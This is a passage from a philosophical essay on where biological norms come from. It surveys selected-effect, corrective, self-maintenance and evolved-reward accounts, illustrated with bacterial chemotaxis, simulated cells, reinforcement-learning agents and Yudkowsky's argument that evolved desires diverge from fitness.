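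The comparison with gold has a weakness. A chemist can tell gold from fool's gold by testing it, but no test could tell the double's heart from the original. Atomic number explains how gold behaves now, whereas the double's heart would behave the same way without the history. So Millikan can consistently reject the counterexample, but her opponents may still think she has defined the wrong thing.

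Real organisms raise a similar difficulty. When a useful mutation first appears, its bearer has no ancestors that benefited from it, so the trait has no selected function yet. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports Justin Garson's claim that Millikan's theory also misses behaviour learned through reward and punishment. Garson and David Papineau have therefore proposed that a trait can also acquire a function when a selection process retains it in preference to others without copying it. Their proposal might extend to the parts of a trained machine.

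Other philosophers give up the historical requirement. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Functions* (2024) outlines a rival account on which a trait's function is its regular contribution to the organism's biological goals, such as survival and reproduction. The accidental bacterium would then have functions as soon as it started living. Supporters of the view that norms come from self-maintenance reverse the order of explanation. On their view, as Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) describe it in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, selection favours a trait because it already has a normative function in the living system. This has some appeal in the case of the first organism with a useful mutation, since the mutation did help that organism. A selected-effect theorist can reply that the mutation caused the organism to survive, but that this does not yet amount to meeting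 a standard.

### The charge that these are only as-if norms

That answer is risky, because a sceptic can apply it to the ancestors as well. Pumping caused them to survive, but if causing survival is not the same as meeting a standard, it is unclear how a long series of such causes could create a standard.

Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes two sceptics. William James wrote in 1890 that we talk as though survival were a real goal in nature, against which an animal's reactions could be judged. He thought those reactions were useful or harmful only from the point of view of some intelligence that takes an interest in them, perhaps the animal's own. Paul Sheldon Davies argued in 2001 that intentions determine what artefacts are for, but "nothing fixes the functions of natural systems". He suggested that human psychology inclines us to see stable, self-perpetuating systems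 as though their parts had tasks. Both can accept all of the biology. On their view, we can describe a heart as failing because it helps us to think, just as we can describe an atom as a tiny solar system.

Robert Cummins proposed an account of functions that doesn't appeal to purposes. In *Functional analysis*, he complained that philosophers hadn't defended their usual assumptions about functional explanation. He thought biologists cite a part's function to explain how an organism works, not why it has that part. On his account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system that we want to understand. As Millikan observes, on this account clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud can't malfunction.

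Cummins also argues that an organism has its traits because of its genes, so the effects of a trait do not explain its presence. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If a trait made the difference between life and death for an ancestor, it helps to explain why the present animal exists. She seems right, but she shows only that the history is a real explanation. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, tries to combine the two approaches by using Cummins's kind of analysis to identify a trait's proper functions. This makes functions more useful to biologists but does not answer James.

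Fodor's indeterminacy problem makes the charge harder to reject. If the history of selection does not determine whether the receptors are for tracking aspartate or for finding food, then perhaps the person describing them decides.

Sceptics would also have to give up some explanations that scientists use. Bauer (2015), in *Normative Characterization in Biological and Cognitive Explanations*, points out that scientists explain why birds fly into windows by saying that the birds misperceive glass as open space. If no bird ever literally makes an error, it is doubtful that birds literally represent anything. Bauer concedes that another kind of explanation might replace this one, so the argument does not prove the sceptic wrong.

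The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. Millikan uses "normative" to mean only that there is a measure from which things can depart, and she denies that her term "proper function" is evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports that teleological theories treat functional norms as descriptive, not prescriptive. James was attacking the idea that survival is "a sort of actual should-be", and Millikan does not need to defend that idea.

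### Whether failing a norm causes anything

Bauer also questions whether a standard derived from natural selection could have any effect. Breaking a human rule often has consequences, such as a reprimand, but the same lineages would die out whether or not a standard of success applied to them. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, concedes that selected functions lack the relevant kind of causal power, but argues that they still have an important role when physiologists explain how complex systems operate.

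Bauer thinks that a real norm requires more: a mechanism that corrects departures from it. A system that moves at random among states A, B and C, with an equal chance of being in any of them at the next step, spends a third of its time in each in the long run. If a mechanism always returns it to A from B or C, but lets it move at random from A as before, it will spend 60 per cent of its time in A and 20 per cent in each of the others. Being in B now has a consequence, and we can say that the system ought to be in A. A wall that kept the system out of B would not have this effect, because it does nothing to a system that has got past it.

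Many biological processes work by correction. Sweating, for example, brings a person's temperature down after they overheat. According to Bauer, a flatworm in the open is in an incorrect state because its light-sensing cells will make it move until it is under cover. The danger of being eaten explains why flatworms evolved this response, but it isn't what makes the state incorrect. In his earlier dissertation, Bauer lists three kinds of counterfeit norm, in which targeted correction is absent, correction is random, or correction is "merely historical". The last kind is a direct problem for the selected-effect theory, because selection removed many bad hearts in the past, but there may be nothing now that corrects the bad heart in a particular patient.

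By Bauer's test, the cell may have a norm of climbing the gradient, which it meets even when the gradient is of the decoy, methyl-aspartate. The cell has two corrective mechanisms, and both work normally in methyl-aspartate. It tumbles sooner when it runs down the gradient, and CheR and CheB restore CheA's activity when it changes. Nothing in the circuit corrects the cell for climbing towards something inedible. If methyl-aspartate became common, cells that ignored it might leave more descendants, and Bauer does count selection as a corrective process. But selection would correct the population over generations and would do nothing for the cell that is swimming the wrong way.

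I doubt that correction can replace selected effects as the source of biological norms. Bauer accepts that if a flatworm's corrective mechanism stopped working, being in the open would no longer be incorrect for it. That seems backwards, since a broken mechanism is a failure that a theory of norms should explain. He also accepts that non-living systems can have norms, which seems to include a ball that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl. I find it easier to accept his more modest conclusion that a trait may really have a function even if the associated norm is only a useful way of speaking, and that biologists must find out case by case whether anything enforces the norm.

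Selected effects supply a norm in the least demanding sense. The heart and the swimming bacterium are subject to a standard, as Millikan uses the word, that no designer chose. Being subject to such a standard does not give an organism a state that evaluates its situation. The crystals in a magnetic bacterium have a function, but they turn the cell much as the Earth's field turns a compass needle, and they do not assess whether the new direction is good. Where an animal does have an evaluating state, such as a taste for sugar, the theory can help specify what that state is supposed to track and when it is wrong.

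The theory also does not supply a concept of the right thing to do. Dretske relied on natural functions to explain representation, but he later denied that a plant acts with a purpose when its flowers change colour and attract pollinators, because the flowers would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. A person who recognises that selection favoured her taste for sugar because sugar fed her ancestors still has to decide whether to eat a piece of cake.

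## Norms from an organism's need to maintain itself

On the selected-effect theory, a bacterium with no ancestors can't succeed or fail at anything, but it would still starve without food. Some philosophers and biologists think that needing food to survive is enough to give it norms. On their view, food is good for a bacterium because of how the bacterium works now, regardless of its ancestry.

### Living things that must keep making themselves

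Unlike a stone, a bacterium lasts only if it keeps taking in material and using it to replace its parts, including the parts that do the replacing. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this process *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making". In a passage that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, the philosopher Hans Jonas argues that an organism continues to exist only because of what it does, so there are things it has to do, and he concludes that "to be" is its "intrinsic goal".

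What an organism has to do to maintain itself depends on how it works. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell that bursts above 57°C because its reactions speed up and it can't release the waste fast enough. The cell's chemistry sets this limit without anyone having to decide what is too hot, and a cell with different chemistry would have a different limit.

In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) define functions in a similar way. A heart pumps blood to the rest of the body, and the body feeds and repairs the heart, so each helps keep the other in existence. They call this mutual dependence *closure* and define a trait's function as its contribution to closure. A heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to make a noise. The selected-effect theory gives the same answer but relies on the heart's ancestry to reach it.

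Autopoiesis alone gives a crude standard, because a cell either maintains itself or dies, with nothing in between. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo added a requirement called *adaptivity*. Roughly, when an adaptive system is close to the limit of what it can survive, it can distinguish changes that move it towards the limit from changes that move it away, and can act to reverse the dangerous ones. Barandiaran and Egbert think this is the most complete definition available, but they point out that it doesn't specify how close to the limit the system must be, or how to measure its movement towards it. They built a simulated cell to make these ideas precise.

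### A simulated cell

The cell's metabolism is a single quantity, A, which stands for the concentration of all the chemicals that keep the metabolism going. F is the concentration of food. Two units of A can turn one unit of food into another unit of A. This reaction can also run backwards, and A decays steadily into waste. With the rates that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, this gives:

rate of change of A = 0.5 × F × A² − 0.075 × A³ − A

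The first term is production, the second is the backward reaction and the third is decay. Suppose F stays at 1.4. If A is 3, the rate is 6.3 − 2.025 − 3 = 1.275, so the cell grows until A levels off at about 7.6. If A is 1, the rate is 0.7 − 0.075 − 1 = −0.375, and the cell shrinks to nothing. The dividing line is at about 1.76, so one cell can survive and another die with the same food supply. When F is below about 1.1, no amount of A can sustain itself.

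A living cell can therefore be in one of three regions:

- In the *viable region*, it will survive if its food supply stays as it is.
- In the *precarious region*, it will die unless its food supply improves.
- In the *terminal region*, it is still alive, but no improvement can come fast enough to save it, perhaps because food can pass through its membrane only so quickly.

For each point in the precarious region, there is a smallest steady increase in food that would return the cell to the viable region in time. Barandiaran and Egbert call these required increases the *normative field*. A cell with plenty of A and slightly too little food has time to recover and needs only a slow increase, but a cell short of both needs a fast one, because the food level needed to stop the decline rises as A falls. For example, a cell with A at 3 and F at 1.0 is shrinking, and an immediate rise in F to about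 1.12 would stop the decline. If F rose only after A had fallen to 2, it would have to reach 1.3, and if A had fallen to 1, it would have to reach 2.15.

The normative field makes the norm a matter of degree, which autopoiesis alone does not. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reactions and their rates, but the line between recovery and death follows from the equation. Many earlier modelers instead assumed a range of safe values for food or water and studied how an animal might stay within it.

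They expect that the boundary of a real organism's viable region can move. An animal gradually exposed to a poison may come to tolerate a dose that would once have killed it. Its viable region has then changed within its own lifetime, without natural selection.

### When behaviour follows the norm

Next, Barandiaran and Egbert let the cell swim. It runs and tumbles much as *E. coli* does, with a small random error that sometimes makes it misjudge whether the food concentration is rising. They count the cell's behaviour as following the norm if it changes the cell's situation in the direction the normative field requires, as going against the norm if it has the opposite effect, and as neutral if it does neither.

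The paper shows three typical cells, which start at different distances from the richest food. One starts in the precarious region, swims towards the food and then turns away. It recovers and enters the viable region, leaves it, and finally returns and stays. It would have died without swimming, but it made two mistakes on the way. Another drifts slightly down the gradient, then climbs too slowly to survive.

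The cell that dies is following the norm while it climbs, because the test concerns the direction of its behaviour, not the outcome. This seems right, since we wouldn't say that a starving animal made a mistake by walking towards food that was too far away. A cell could also survive without following any norm, for example if a current carried it to food, because the definition covers only changes that the system itself brings about.

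In a second version, the cell always swims straight up the gradient. It can survive from many starting points where a motionless cell would die, but not from all. A cell whose A has fallen to 1 needs an F of 2.15, but F is only 2 at the richest point, so the cell will die whatever it does. Barandiaran and Egbert call such positions the *futile region*.

The simulation shows that "better" and "worse" can be measured for a single cell with no designer or ancestors, but not that these measurements are norms. Barandiaran and Egbert hope to avoid Hume's objection by following Kant, who looked for norms in the conditions that make something possible. Truthfulness, for example, is a norm of conversation because people couldn't communicate if everybody always lied. Barandiaran and Egbert similarly derive the cell's norms from what makes its existence possible. But a sceptic such as William James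 could accept every number in the model and say that the cell needs food *if* it is to survive, and that the same kind of conditional is true of anything that needs something to continue.

They also concede that norms have no causal effect. The normative field describes what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and nothing inside the cell contains it. So their account doesn't meet Bauer's demand for a mechanism that enforces the norm. But the standard still applies when the mechanism breaks, because a cell that has lost its flagella needs food as much as it did before.

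### Information that helps a cell survive

Viability can also help us distinguish useful from useless information. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed in 2018 that information is meaningful to a system to the extent that losing it would make the system less likely to survive. To measure this, we first calculate how much better we can predict what the system does next if we know the state of its surroundings as well as its own state. We then scramble or restrict what the system can detect, and see how far we can reduce the surroundings' influence before the system becomes less likely to survive.

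Brand and colleagues applied the method to their simulated bacterium, which lives on a grid and can count up to nine nutrients in its own square and the eight around it. They ran the simulation 20,000 times and capped the count at a lower number in some versions, so that a bacterium with a cap of four couldn't tell four nutrients from seven. When two new nutrients appeared at each step, a cap of four or more hardly reduced survival, but a lower cap reduced it considerably. When only one appeared, a cap of three was enough. The bacterium's behaviour still responded to higher counts when it could make them, but this did little to keep it alive.

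This method is a good way to find out which facts about a bacterium's surroundings matter to its survival. However, Brand and colleagues had to choose a measure of viability, and they chose the percentage of simulated bacteria still alive. The same calculation would work with any other score. We could measure which information helps a bacterium stay in the left half of the grid, but nobody would conclude that it ought to stay there. So the method can't show that survival is the right standard, although the self-maintenance view would explain why survival is a less arbitrary choice than staying in the left half of the grid.

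### The decoy, and cells that sense their own metabolism

By this test, whether chasing the decoy violates the norm depends on the cell's condition. Suppose a cell is short of food, the little food around it is spread evenly, and it is climbing a gradient of the decoy, methyl-aspartate. Climbing doesn't improve its food supply, so its behaviour is neutral, which Barandiaran and Egbert note can be deadly in the precarious region. If the climb takes it away from food, it violates the norm. But a cell that is well fed and stays so is in the viable region, where the norm requires no increase, so it can chase the decoy without violating the norm.

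On Millikan's account, the receptor circuit fails to get the cell fed in all of these situations. The self-maintenance view better explains why the failure matters to the cell, since a well-fed bacterium loses little by swimming towards something useless. But it has more trouble explaining how the cell could be *mistaken*. If real food happened to lie at the top of the decoy gradient, climbing it would still pass the self-maintenance test, though only by luck. A theory of error should presumably distinguish this cell from one that found food because it detected food.

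Barandiaran and Egbert recognise a version of this problem. In their model more food is always better, so a cell that responds to food will do what its metabolism requires even though its metabolism has no influence on how it swims. Such a cell follows its norms blindly, and they doubt that it is an agent in the full sense. They suggest making the cell's behaviour depend on A as well as, or instead of, F. If a starving cell tumbled more often as its metabolism failed, it would start to wander instead of continuing to climb towards methyl-aspartate, and might find food.

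Some real bacteria steer by whether their food is actually feeding them. One of them, *Azospirillum brasilense*, ignores a decoy that it can't metabolise. It therefore comes closer than *E. coli* to having an inner state that evaluates its situation. But a chemical that sped up its metabolism at first and poisoned it an hour later might still attract it, because a cell can sense only how its metabolism is doing now.

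### Whether the bacterium is an agent

In *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency*, Hugh Desmond argues that pursuing a goal such as self-maintenance isn't enough to make an organism an agent. If natural selection built the behaviour, he argues, then selection has "pre-decided" what the organism will do, and the organism doesn't cause the behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower causes its own mowing. On his account, an organism acts for itself only when its inherited goals conflict and don't determine how to resolve the conflict. A gazelle that sees a lion approaching can't both graze and flee, and no general rule ranks eating above safety. It has to weigh them in the circumstances, somewhat as a judge weighs the details of a case when choosing a sentence.

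*E. coli* also faces conflicting signals. The receptor that detects aspartate, which attracts the cell, also detects certain metal ions, which repel it. Another detects both serine, an attractant, and leucine, a repellent. When signals compete, Desmond reports, the bacteria show "pausing behavior". The receptors also sit in clusters and affect one another's output. If a cluster's arrangement is unique to one cell and not inherited, that would be some reason to attribute the result to the cell itself. Desmond leaves open whether chemotaxis is ever agency, because only detailed studies of single cells could show whether selection has already settled how they resolve such conflicts.

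Those studies might not settle the question either. Desmond says that neither a random choice nor following an inherited rule counts as deliberation, and it is hard to think of an observation of a bacterium that would exclude both. He also considers a rock balanced on a precipice, which could fall either way until the wind tips it over. He says the laws of motion have pre-decided what the rock will do, but the same laws apply to the gazelle. He answers that with an organism we should compare agency with natural selection as an explanation, not with physics, so what counts as pre-deciding differs between the two cases.

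A cell climbing a single decoy gradient probably faces no conflict, so it would not be deliberating. Deliberation also does not explain why any of the cell's goals is worth pursuing, since the goals an organism weighs come mainly from natural selection. Desmond's theory of when behaviour belongs to the organism can be true whether norms come from ancestry or from self-maintenance.

Fulda (2017) gives a less demanding account in *Natural Agency*. He thinks the assumption that agents must think forces a bad choice between calling bacteria mere automata and crediting them with full-blown cognition. He instead defines agency as the capacity to respond to *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities for action in an organism's surroundings. In his view, bacteria adapt their behaviour too well to be mere machines, but they lack a thinking agent's open-ended responsiveness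 to rational norms. On this account, agency is a matter of degree, and a bacterium can be an agent without having a concept of the right thing to do.

### Parents, workers and flames

A norm based on self-maintenance has difficulty accounting for behavior that harms the organism. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. If the only standard is the fish's own survival, it would do better to stay in the sea, and its reproductive organs would contribute nothing. The selected-effect theory avoids this problem, since those organs exist today because they produced offspring in the past. Bacteria are also puzzling, because when *E. coli* divides, the original cell doesn't die, but it is hard to say which of the two new cells it has become.

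Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, reply that the organisation a trait helps to maintain can extend beyond one individual. Parent and offspring have the same organisation, and reproduction keeps it going after the parent dies. This gives spawning a function, but it weakens the original idea. Jonas's argument started from an individual that must act or cease to exist, and spawning doesn't keep the salmon alive. The standard now belongs to an organisation that lasts for generations, so it is harder to claim that norms can be found in the organism as it is now.

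Sterile workers make the problem worse, because they don't reproduce. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually tears her body and dies. One reply is that the colony is the system that maintains itself, and it feeds and replaces its workers as a body does its cells. Cells in our bodies also destroy themselves when they are damaged, and we count this as healthy. But if both the bee and the colony maintain themselves, the same sting can be bad for the bee and good for the colony. A defender of the view must then either give a reason to prefer one standard or accept that there is no further question about whether the sting is good. Accepting this seems reasonable for the word "good", but it doesn't tell us what the bee should do.

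Some nonliving systems also maintain themselves. A candle flame melts wax, draws it up the wick and vaporises it, and the burning vapour keeps the flame hot. If we shrink the flame too far, it goes out even with plenty of wax left, much as the simulated cell dies when A falls below its threshold. A hurricane keeps itself going by drawing in warm, moist air, which releases heat as its water condenses. Yet few people think a flame has failed at anything when it goes out.

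Mossio and colleagues attribute functions only to self-maintaining systems that are also closed and "differentiated", with distinct parts that make different contributions and depend on one another. A bacterium has thousands of kinds of protein that fit this description, while a flame seems to have no such parts. Critics have replied that a flame, examined closely, has them too. Its heat forms the pool of wax that holds its fuel and creates the air current that brings it oxygen. Whether a flame counts as differentiated may then depend on how finely we describe it, and the norms would depend on whoever describes the system after all.

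Barandiaran and Egbert face the same difficulty, because they admit that a single reaction like the one in their model is too simple to be a biological individual. Their definitions could apply to a forest fire, which dries out the wood ahead of it and so secures its own fuel. Supporters of the view could accept that fires have norms to a very slight degree, as McShea accepts that a ball in a bowl has a goal. Otherwise they need to explain what a bacterium has that a fire lacks, and the most obvious difference is that natural selection shaped the bacterium's parts to work together.

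## Values as evolved stand-ins for fitness

According to Heylighen, a bacterium has an inner drive that a fire lacks. The force that keeps a flame going comes from outside it, just as gravity keeps a river flowing. Organisms, he thinks, have a drive to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves, which evolution has refined from that outside force. A drive needs a direction, so an organism must somehow distinguish what helps it from what threatens it, and Heylighen takes this distinction to be the origin of value. He agrees with the self-maintenance view about why food is good for a bacterium, but he is more interested in the inner mechanisms that natural selection built to sort good from bad.

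### Selectors that act before death does

An animal with no sense of taste might get no warning that a berry is poisonous before the berry kills it. If some animals happen to find the poison bitter and spit it out, selection will spread this reaction through the population. Animals can then reject the berry before it kills them, without knowing anything about poison.

Donald Campbell, the founder of evolutionary epistemology (the study of knowledge as a product of evolution), called a mechanism like taste a *vicarious selector*. As Heylighen explains it, taste selects among an animal's possible actions, replacing natural selection, which would otherwise have selected among the animals themselves.

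Campbell thought these selectors form a nested hierarchy, in which the ones that evolved later are usually more abstract and deal with more distant consequences. Pain, for example, makes an animal pull away from a thorn before it is badly hurt. An animal that can see a thorn bush and imagine stepping into it can avoid the pain as well. Imagined pain stands in for real pain, and real pain stands in for injury, which reduces the number of offspring an animal leaves.

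Heylighen extends the hierarchy down to the first cells. He considers the cell membrane a primitive value system because it lets in food and keeps out toxins. He also includes bacterial chemotaxis, because the cell changes direction when its situation worsens. Animals have taste and pain, hormones that track their reserves of energy and water, and neurotransmitters that affect fear, curiosity and attachment. Humans add beliefs, reasoning and social norms.

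The membrane is the least convincing member of this series. It sorts molecules, but so does a sieve, and sorting does not require any state that registers whether the cell's situation is improving. Chemotaxis is more convincing, because the activity of the enzyme CheA comes close to being an inner state that evaluates the cell's situation. In a gradient of the decoy, methyl-aspartate, this state registers an improvement although the cell is no nearer to food. Heylighen's example of a selector's mistake is an animal that eats a sweet but poisonous fruit, and he would presumably count the bacterium's response as a mistake too. The animal may have other selectors, such as nausea, that can still save it, whereas *E. coli* has little that could stop it from climbing the gradient.

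According to Heylighen, organisms never combine all their evaluations into a single score. Each selector deals with its own part of the problem, and he compares conscious reflection to a discussion among them that ends when the person settles on a goal. He calls the ability to set one's own goals in this way *autotely*, and thinks that humans and probably other mammals have it but language models do not.

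### Inherited rewards and learned behaviour

Computer scientists have a more exact version of the idea, although it uses a single score. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores an agent's states or actions, and the agent learns behavior that brings higher scores. Pramanik and colleagues chose the penalties for their simulated bacterium themselves, whereas Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ask which reward function would give an agent the highest fitness.

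The definition starts with an agent that learns in a fixed way and a range of environments it might face. The agent gets a reward function *r*, enters an environment drawn at random, and learns over its lifetime. The record of its life is a history, *h*, and a fitness function *F* assigns that history a number. The *optimal reward function* is the *r* that produces the highest average *F*(*h*) across the environments. The agent learns only from *r*, so *F* affects its learning only if *r* reflects it.

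Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and their locations varied from agent to agent. Eating relieved an agent's hunger for one step and added one point to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10 per cent chance of returning at each step. The agents lived for 75,000 steps.

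The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one assigned:

- −0.05 to being hungry and thirsty
- −0.01 to being hungry but not thirsty
- 1.0 to being thirsty but not hungry
- 0.5 to being neither

A hungry agent therefore lost an extra 0.04 at each step if it was also thirsty, even though thirst did not directly affect its fitness. Many reward functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of these penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough.

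Evolution can give agents an inherited penalty for thirst, which helps wherever they live because every agent needs water. Each agent still has to learn where the water is, because its location varies.

Another experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was inside boxes, and an agent could eat it only in the step after opening a box, while the box was half open. In one version, the agents lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The best of 54,000 reward functions reduced the penalty for hunger from 0.05 to 0.01 when a box was half open. Agents with this reward function learned to open boxes while they were still empty, so they were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with a reward based on fitness had to start learning at that point.

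Singh and colleagues found these reward functions by trying every combination on their list, not by simulating evolution. Their results show which rewards selection would favour in such a world, but not whether selection would produce them.

### Why fitness can be a poor reward

An agent can achieve higher fitness by pursuing something other than fitness, because it has only a limited time to learn. A small invented example shows this.

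An animal eats one fruit a day, either red or green. At the end of each ten-day season, it lays one egg for every nourishing fruit it ate that season. Only one colour is nourishing, and which one varies from place to place, so the animal can't inherit the knowledge of which colour to eat. The nourishing fruit is the sweeter one in nine places out of ten, and the less sweet one in the tenth.

Suppose one animal's only reward comes from laying eggs, which in this example is fitness itself. It gets no feedback until the end of the season, so it picks one colour of food at random and sticks to it. It lays either 10 eggs or none that season, for an average of 5. It then knows which colour to eat and lays 10 eggs in every later season.

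Another animal's reward comes from sweetness. It tries one fruit of each colour on the first two days, lays one egg from them, and then eats the sweeter colour for the rest of its life. In its first season it lays 9 eggs in nine places out of ten and 1 egg in the tenth, for an average of 8.2. In each later season it lays 10 eggs in the same nine places and none in the tenth, for an average of 9.

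| Seasons lived | Average eggs if the reward is eggs | Average eggs if the reward is sweetness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 35 | 35.2 |
| 5 | 45 | 44.2 |
| 10 | 95 | 89.2 |

If these animals usually die within four seasons, selection will favour a taste for sweetness over a reward for eggs, even though only eggs count towards fitness here. The taste will also lead a tenth of the animals to eat worthless fruit all their lives. Animals that lived longer would do better with eggs as their reward.

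Real animals usually face a harder problem than the egg-rewarded one, because much of their fitness depends on what happens to their offspring after the parents die. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of a limited agent. With unlimited time and a good enough learning method, a reward for fitness would presumably do as well as any other.

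### Simulated births and deaths

Simulations that combine evolution with learning go back at least to Ackley and Littman (1991), who followed a population through its success and eventual extinction. According to Singh and colleagues, evolution in that simulation acted directly on secondary rewards, signs that a primary reward such as food is coming. The agents in the thirst experiment had to learn those signs for themselves.

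Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let rewards evolve without giving the agents a fitness score at all. Their agents move around a flat world, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving or simply staying alive. An agent with more energy is more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. At each step its reward is:

reward = *w*(food) × food eaten + 0.01 × *w*(action) × effort

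A child inherits the two weights, *w*(food) and *w*(action), with small random changes. It begins life with a random neural network and inherits nothing its parent learned. The weights started close to zero and could range from −10 to 10.

After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was positive in nearly all the agents in all five runs, and usually above 4. The weight for action became slightly negative in three runs, which would help an agent save energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for moving helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, though it may waste energy later. When food was very easy to find, the rewards hardly evolved, probably because almost any behaviour was good enough.

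Their most surprising result was that, in most runs with poison, agents evolved a positive reward for eating it, although a smaller one than for food. The agents could tell poison from ordinary food, and eating a poisonous item drained about half as much energy as an ordinary item provided. Some agents also evolved a negative reward for a poor food that provided a little energy. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection reliably fixed the most important reward and left the less important ones to vary. A population can therefore survive for hundreds of generations even if some of its rewards have the wrong sign.

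Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators, whose rewards also evolved. Each animal now also inherited reward weights for seeing prey and for seeing predators. In three of the five main runs, most of the prey evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In the other two, the prey were mostly attracted to predators but also strongly attracted to one another, so living in groups may have made individual flight less necessary. In the most closely studied run, a lineage that lived in larger groups coexisted with one that turned away from predators more sharply, and the more fearful lineage eventually outnumbered the other.

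When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls, the agents evolved an attraction to the pitfalls in all five runs that did not end in extinction. Hitting a pitfall drained ten times as much energy as one item of food supplied, but some agents survived three or four collisions, and approaching pitfalls helped them find food because it tended to collect there. Predators with large mouths, which made hunting easier, often evolved a negative reward for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint may have kept them from wiping out their prey. In one run, the predators evolved a strong reward for eating and died out after the prey population crashed.

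We therefore can't safely infer from an agent's attraction to something that the thing itself is good for the agent, or that the attraction is a mistake. We also need to know what usually came with the thing in the environment where the reward evolved. The simulations are limited as evidence because the researchers decided in advance that the rewards could respond to food, effort and predators. Selection set only the weights, so the simulations don't show whether it could also have determined which things to evaluate.

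All these agents were also born able to learn from reward. Pontes (2021), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Cognition*, studied how learning itself might evolve, using digital organisms that had to follow a winding trail of nutrients. One evolved organism always turned right first when it sensed a turn, so at every left turn it went off the trail and had to go back. It scored 81 per cent of the maximum. An organism from another run made this mistake once, learned which signal meant left, and scored 98 per cent.

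Learning rarely evolved, and Pontes argues that it depended on simpler reflexes that evolved earlier. Even the organism that never learned could respond to leaving the trail, so it had a crude way of registering that something had gone wrong. Pontes puts a value system at the core of cognition and treats memory, learning and planning as later additions that help an organism decide what to do next.

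Reward-driven learning may in turn help evolution produce faster kinds of learning. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) describes reward as a bottleneck that makes learning inefficient. It proposes that mutations sometimes let other information influence what an organism learns, and that selection keeps these influences when they help. Over many generations, the species would come to rely less on reward.

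### Sweet poison, painted rods and contraception

A stand-in fails when the feature it responds to appears without the benefit that used to come with it. Sweetness usually indicates sugar, but some sweet things are poisonous and others have no calories.

Artificial objects can attract an animal more strongly than the real thing. Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. The biologist Niko Tinbergen found that they pecked even more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The chicks' ancestors needed to distinguish a parent's bill from the other things around a nest. Preferring a painted rod never deprived them of food, so selection could not remove the preference.

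Heylighen compares such failures to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. Schools that aim for high test scores, for instance, may teach to the test and neglect understanding. He thinks evolution limits the damage, because natural selection eliminates organisms that *systematically* make such mistakes and has added new selectors that support the coarse early ones.

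This is too optimistic as a general rule. The simulated agents that evolved a reward for eating poison were making a systematic mistake, but it apparently reduced their fitness too little for selection to remove it. Selection is also slow. Even a variant with a 10 per cent advantage, like the one described earlier, can need about 50 generations to become common. At 25 years per human generation, that would be about 1,250 years, and reliable modern contraceptives have existed for only a few generations.

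Learning could correct some failures faster if the reward could change during an agent's life. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* reports a simulation in which agents modified their own reward functions while they learned. The population gave up a behaviour that brought reward at first but turned out to be harmful. Something still has to guide such changes, though, and it may also be a stand-in for fitness.

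People who use contraception know what it does, so its use can't be explained as a simple failure to recognise something. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, asks why evolution did not make humans care directly about *inclusive genetic fitness*, which counts the reproduction of relatives as well as one's own. He thinks a creature with that single goal is possible in principle, and that it would not need a separate desire for food, because it would know that starving people leave no descendants. It would stop eating sweets if they became harmful, and it would have no interest in sex with birth control.

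He gives two main reasons why evolution didn't make animals pursue fitness directly. First, doing so requires a great deal of knowledge. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and an animal cannot work out that eating fat now will help it survive the winter and breed in the spring. If its brain rewards it for eating fat, it doesn't have to. Second, evolution works by small changes to what already exists. When human ancestors began to reason about distant consequences, their brains already rewarded food, sex, status and much else. Using the new ability to get more of these rewards was a much smaller change than replacing them all with a single goal.

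Natural selection produced what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". Better reasoning can widen the gap between those desires and fitness. For example, an animal that wants sex can invent contraception if it is clever enough. Some writers use this to argue about what trained AI systems may come to want.

### Mistakes, or values of one's own

Evolutionary theory explains why a couple might use contraception, but it doesn't settle whether they are making a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks they aren't. People evolved to love music, novelty and their own children because loving these things helped their ancestors reproduce, but they now value them whether or not doing so still helps. We can judge inclusive fitness by the values we have, and Yudkowsky finds a universe full of efficient replicators unappealing. He admits that the tastes behind this judgement also came from evolution, but he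 doesn't think this matters.

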